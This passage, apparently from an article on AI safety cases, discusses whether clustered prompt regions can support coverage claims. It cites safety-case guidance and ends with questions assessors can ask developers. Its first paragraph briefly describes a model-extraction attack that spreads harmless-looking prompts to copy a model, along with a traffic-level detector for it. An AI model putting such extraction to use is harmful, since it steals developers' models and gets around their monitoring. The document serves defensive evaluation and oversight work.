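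An attacker can also spread an attack over many harmless-looking prompts, for example to copy a model by collecting its answers. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic* (2026) therefore uses maximum mean discrepancy to compare whole windows of traffic with normal use. The comparison can reveal a suspicious pattern, but it isn't meant to identify a single dangerous prompt.

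### What safety-case guidance asks for

A developer could use a coverage claim in a safety case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), on its page *Safety cases at AISI*, describes a safety case as specific to a particular training or deployment context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, quote an older definition that refers to "a given application in a given operating environment". For a general assistant, regions and their traffic shares could help describe that environment.

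Goemans and colleagues treat representativeness as a claim that needs its own evidence. Their template replaces a claim about the world, such as that the model can't help an attacker find software vulnerabilities, with a claim about the model's score on a set of tasks. This replacement is valid only if the tasks and test conditions represent real attacks. As evidence, they suggest experiments with people, expert judgment and checks of whether someone can predict results in untested conditions. A team that has clustered prompts into regions could run such a check by predicting a region's failure rate before testing it. The template sets no numerical threshold for representativeness, and it compares tests with what an attacker would have to do, not with ordinary traffic.

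To deal with new kinds of attack, Goemans and colleagues also ask for monitoring, a written protocol for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. They acknowledge that harm may occur before monitoring catches it, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model.

In established safety engineering, work on a safety case begins during design and continues until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues criticise frontier AI safety cases for relying too heavily on the absence of problems in tests before release. They also object that the cyber template supports its claim about new kinds of attack directly with evidence, without an argument for why the evidence is enough. A coverage claim has the same flaw if it lacks an argument for why the tested prompts are a good guide to the untested ones.

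No developer is confirmed to have used clustered regions this way in a safety case or a system card (the report a company publishes about a new model), though one may have, since companies don't necessarily publish their safety cases. The closest documented practice is deployment simulation, which doesn't need regions. OpenAI uses it in its pre-release safety review, alongside targeted evaluations and red-teaming.

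### Questions for an assessor

Outside assessors usually can't see the traffic behind a claim, because users' conversations are private, as OpenAI's Sheahan and Carroll point out. But they can ask the developer to run the calculation with settings that they choose and to return only the counts. They should also ask:

1. Which products, dates and users does the traffic sample include, and which does it leave out?
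2. Who chose the encoder, K and the minimum number of tests, and had they already seen the coverage figures?
3. What is the lowest figure among the reasonable settings, and how much traffic stays covered in every clustering run?
4. Did the tests in each region come from random draws or from writers, and how many are near-copies?
5. Has the team looked for kinds of prompt within a region on which the model fails more often?
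6. Which regions have no tests, how serious could a failure there be, and how does the overall failure rate account for them?
7. Does the claim apply to long conversations, tools and attachments, or only to single text prompts?
8. How closely did the failure rate forecast for the previous model match the rate after its release?
9. What change in traffic would make the team withdraw the claim, and who has the authority to do so?
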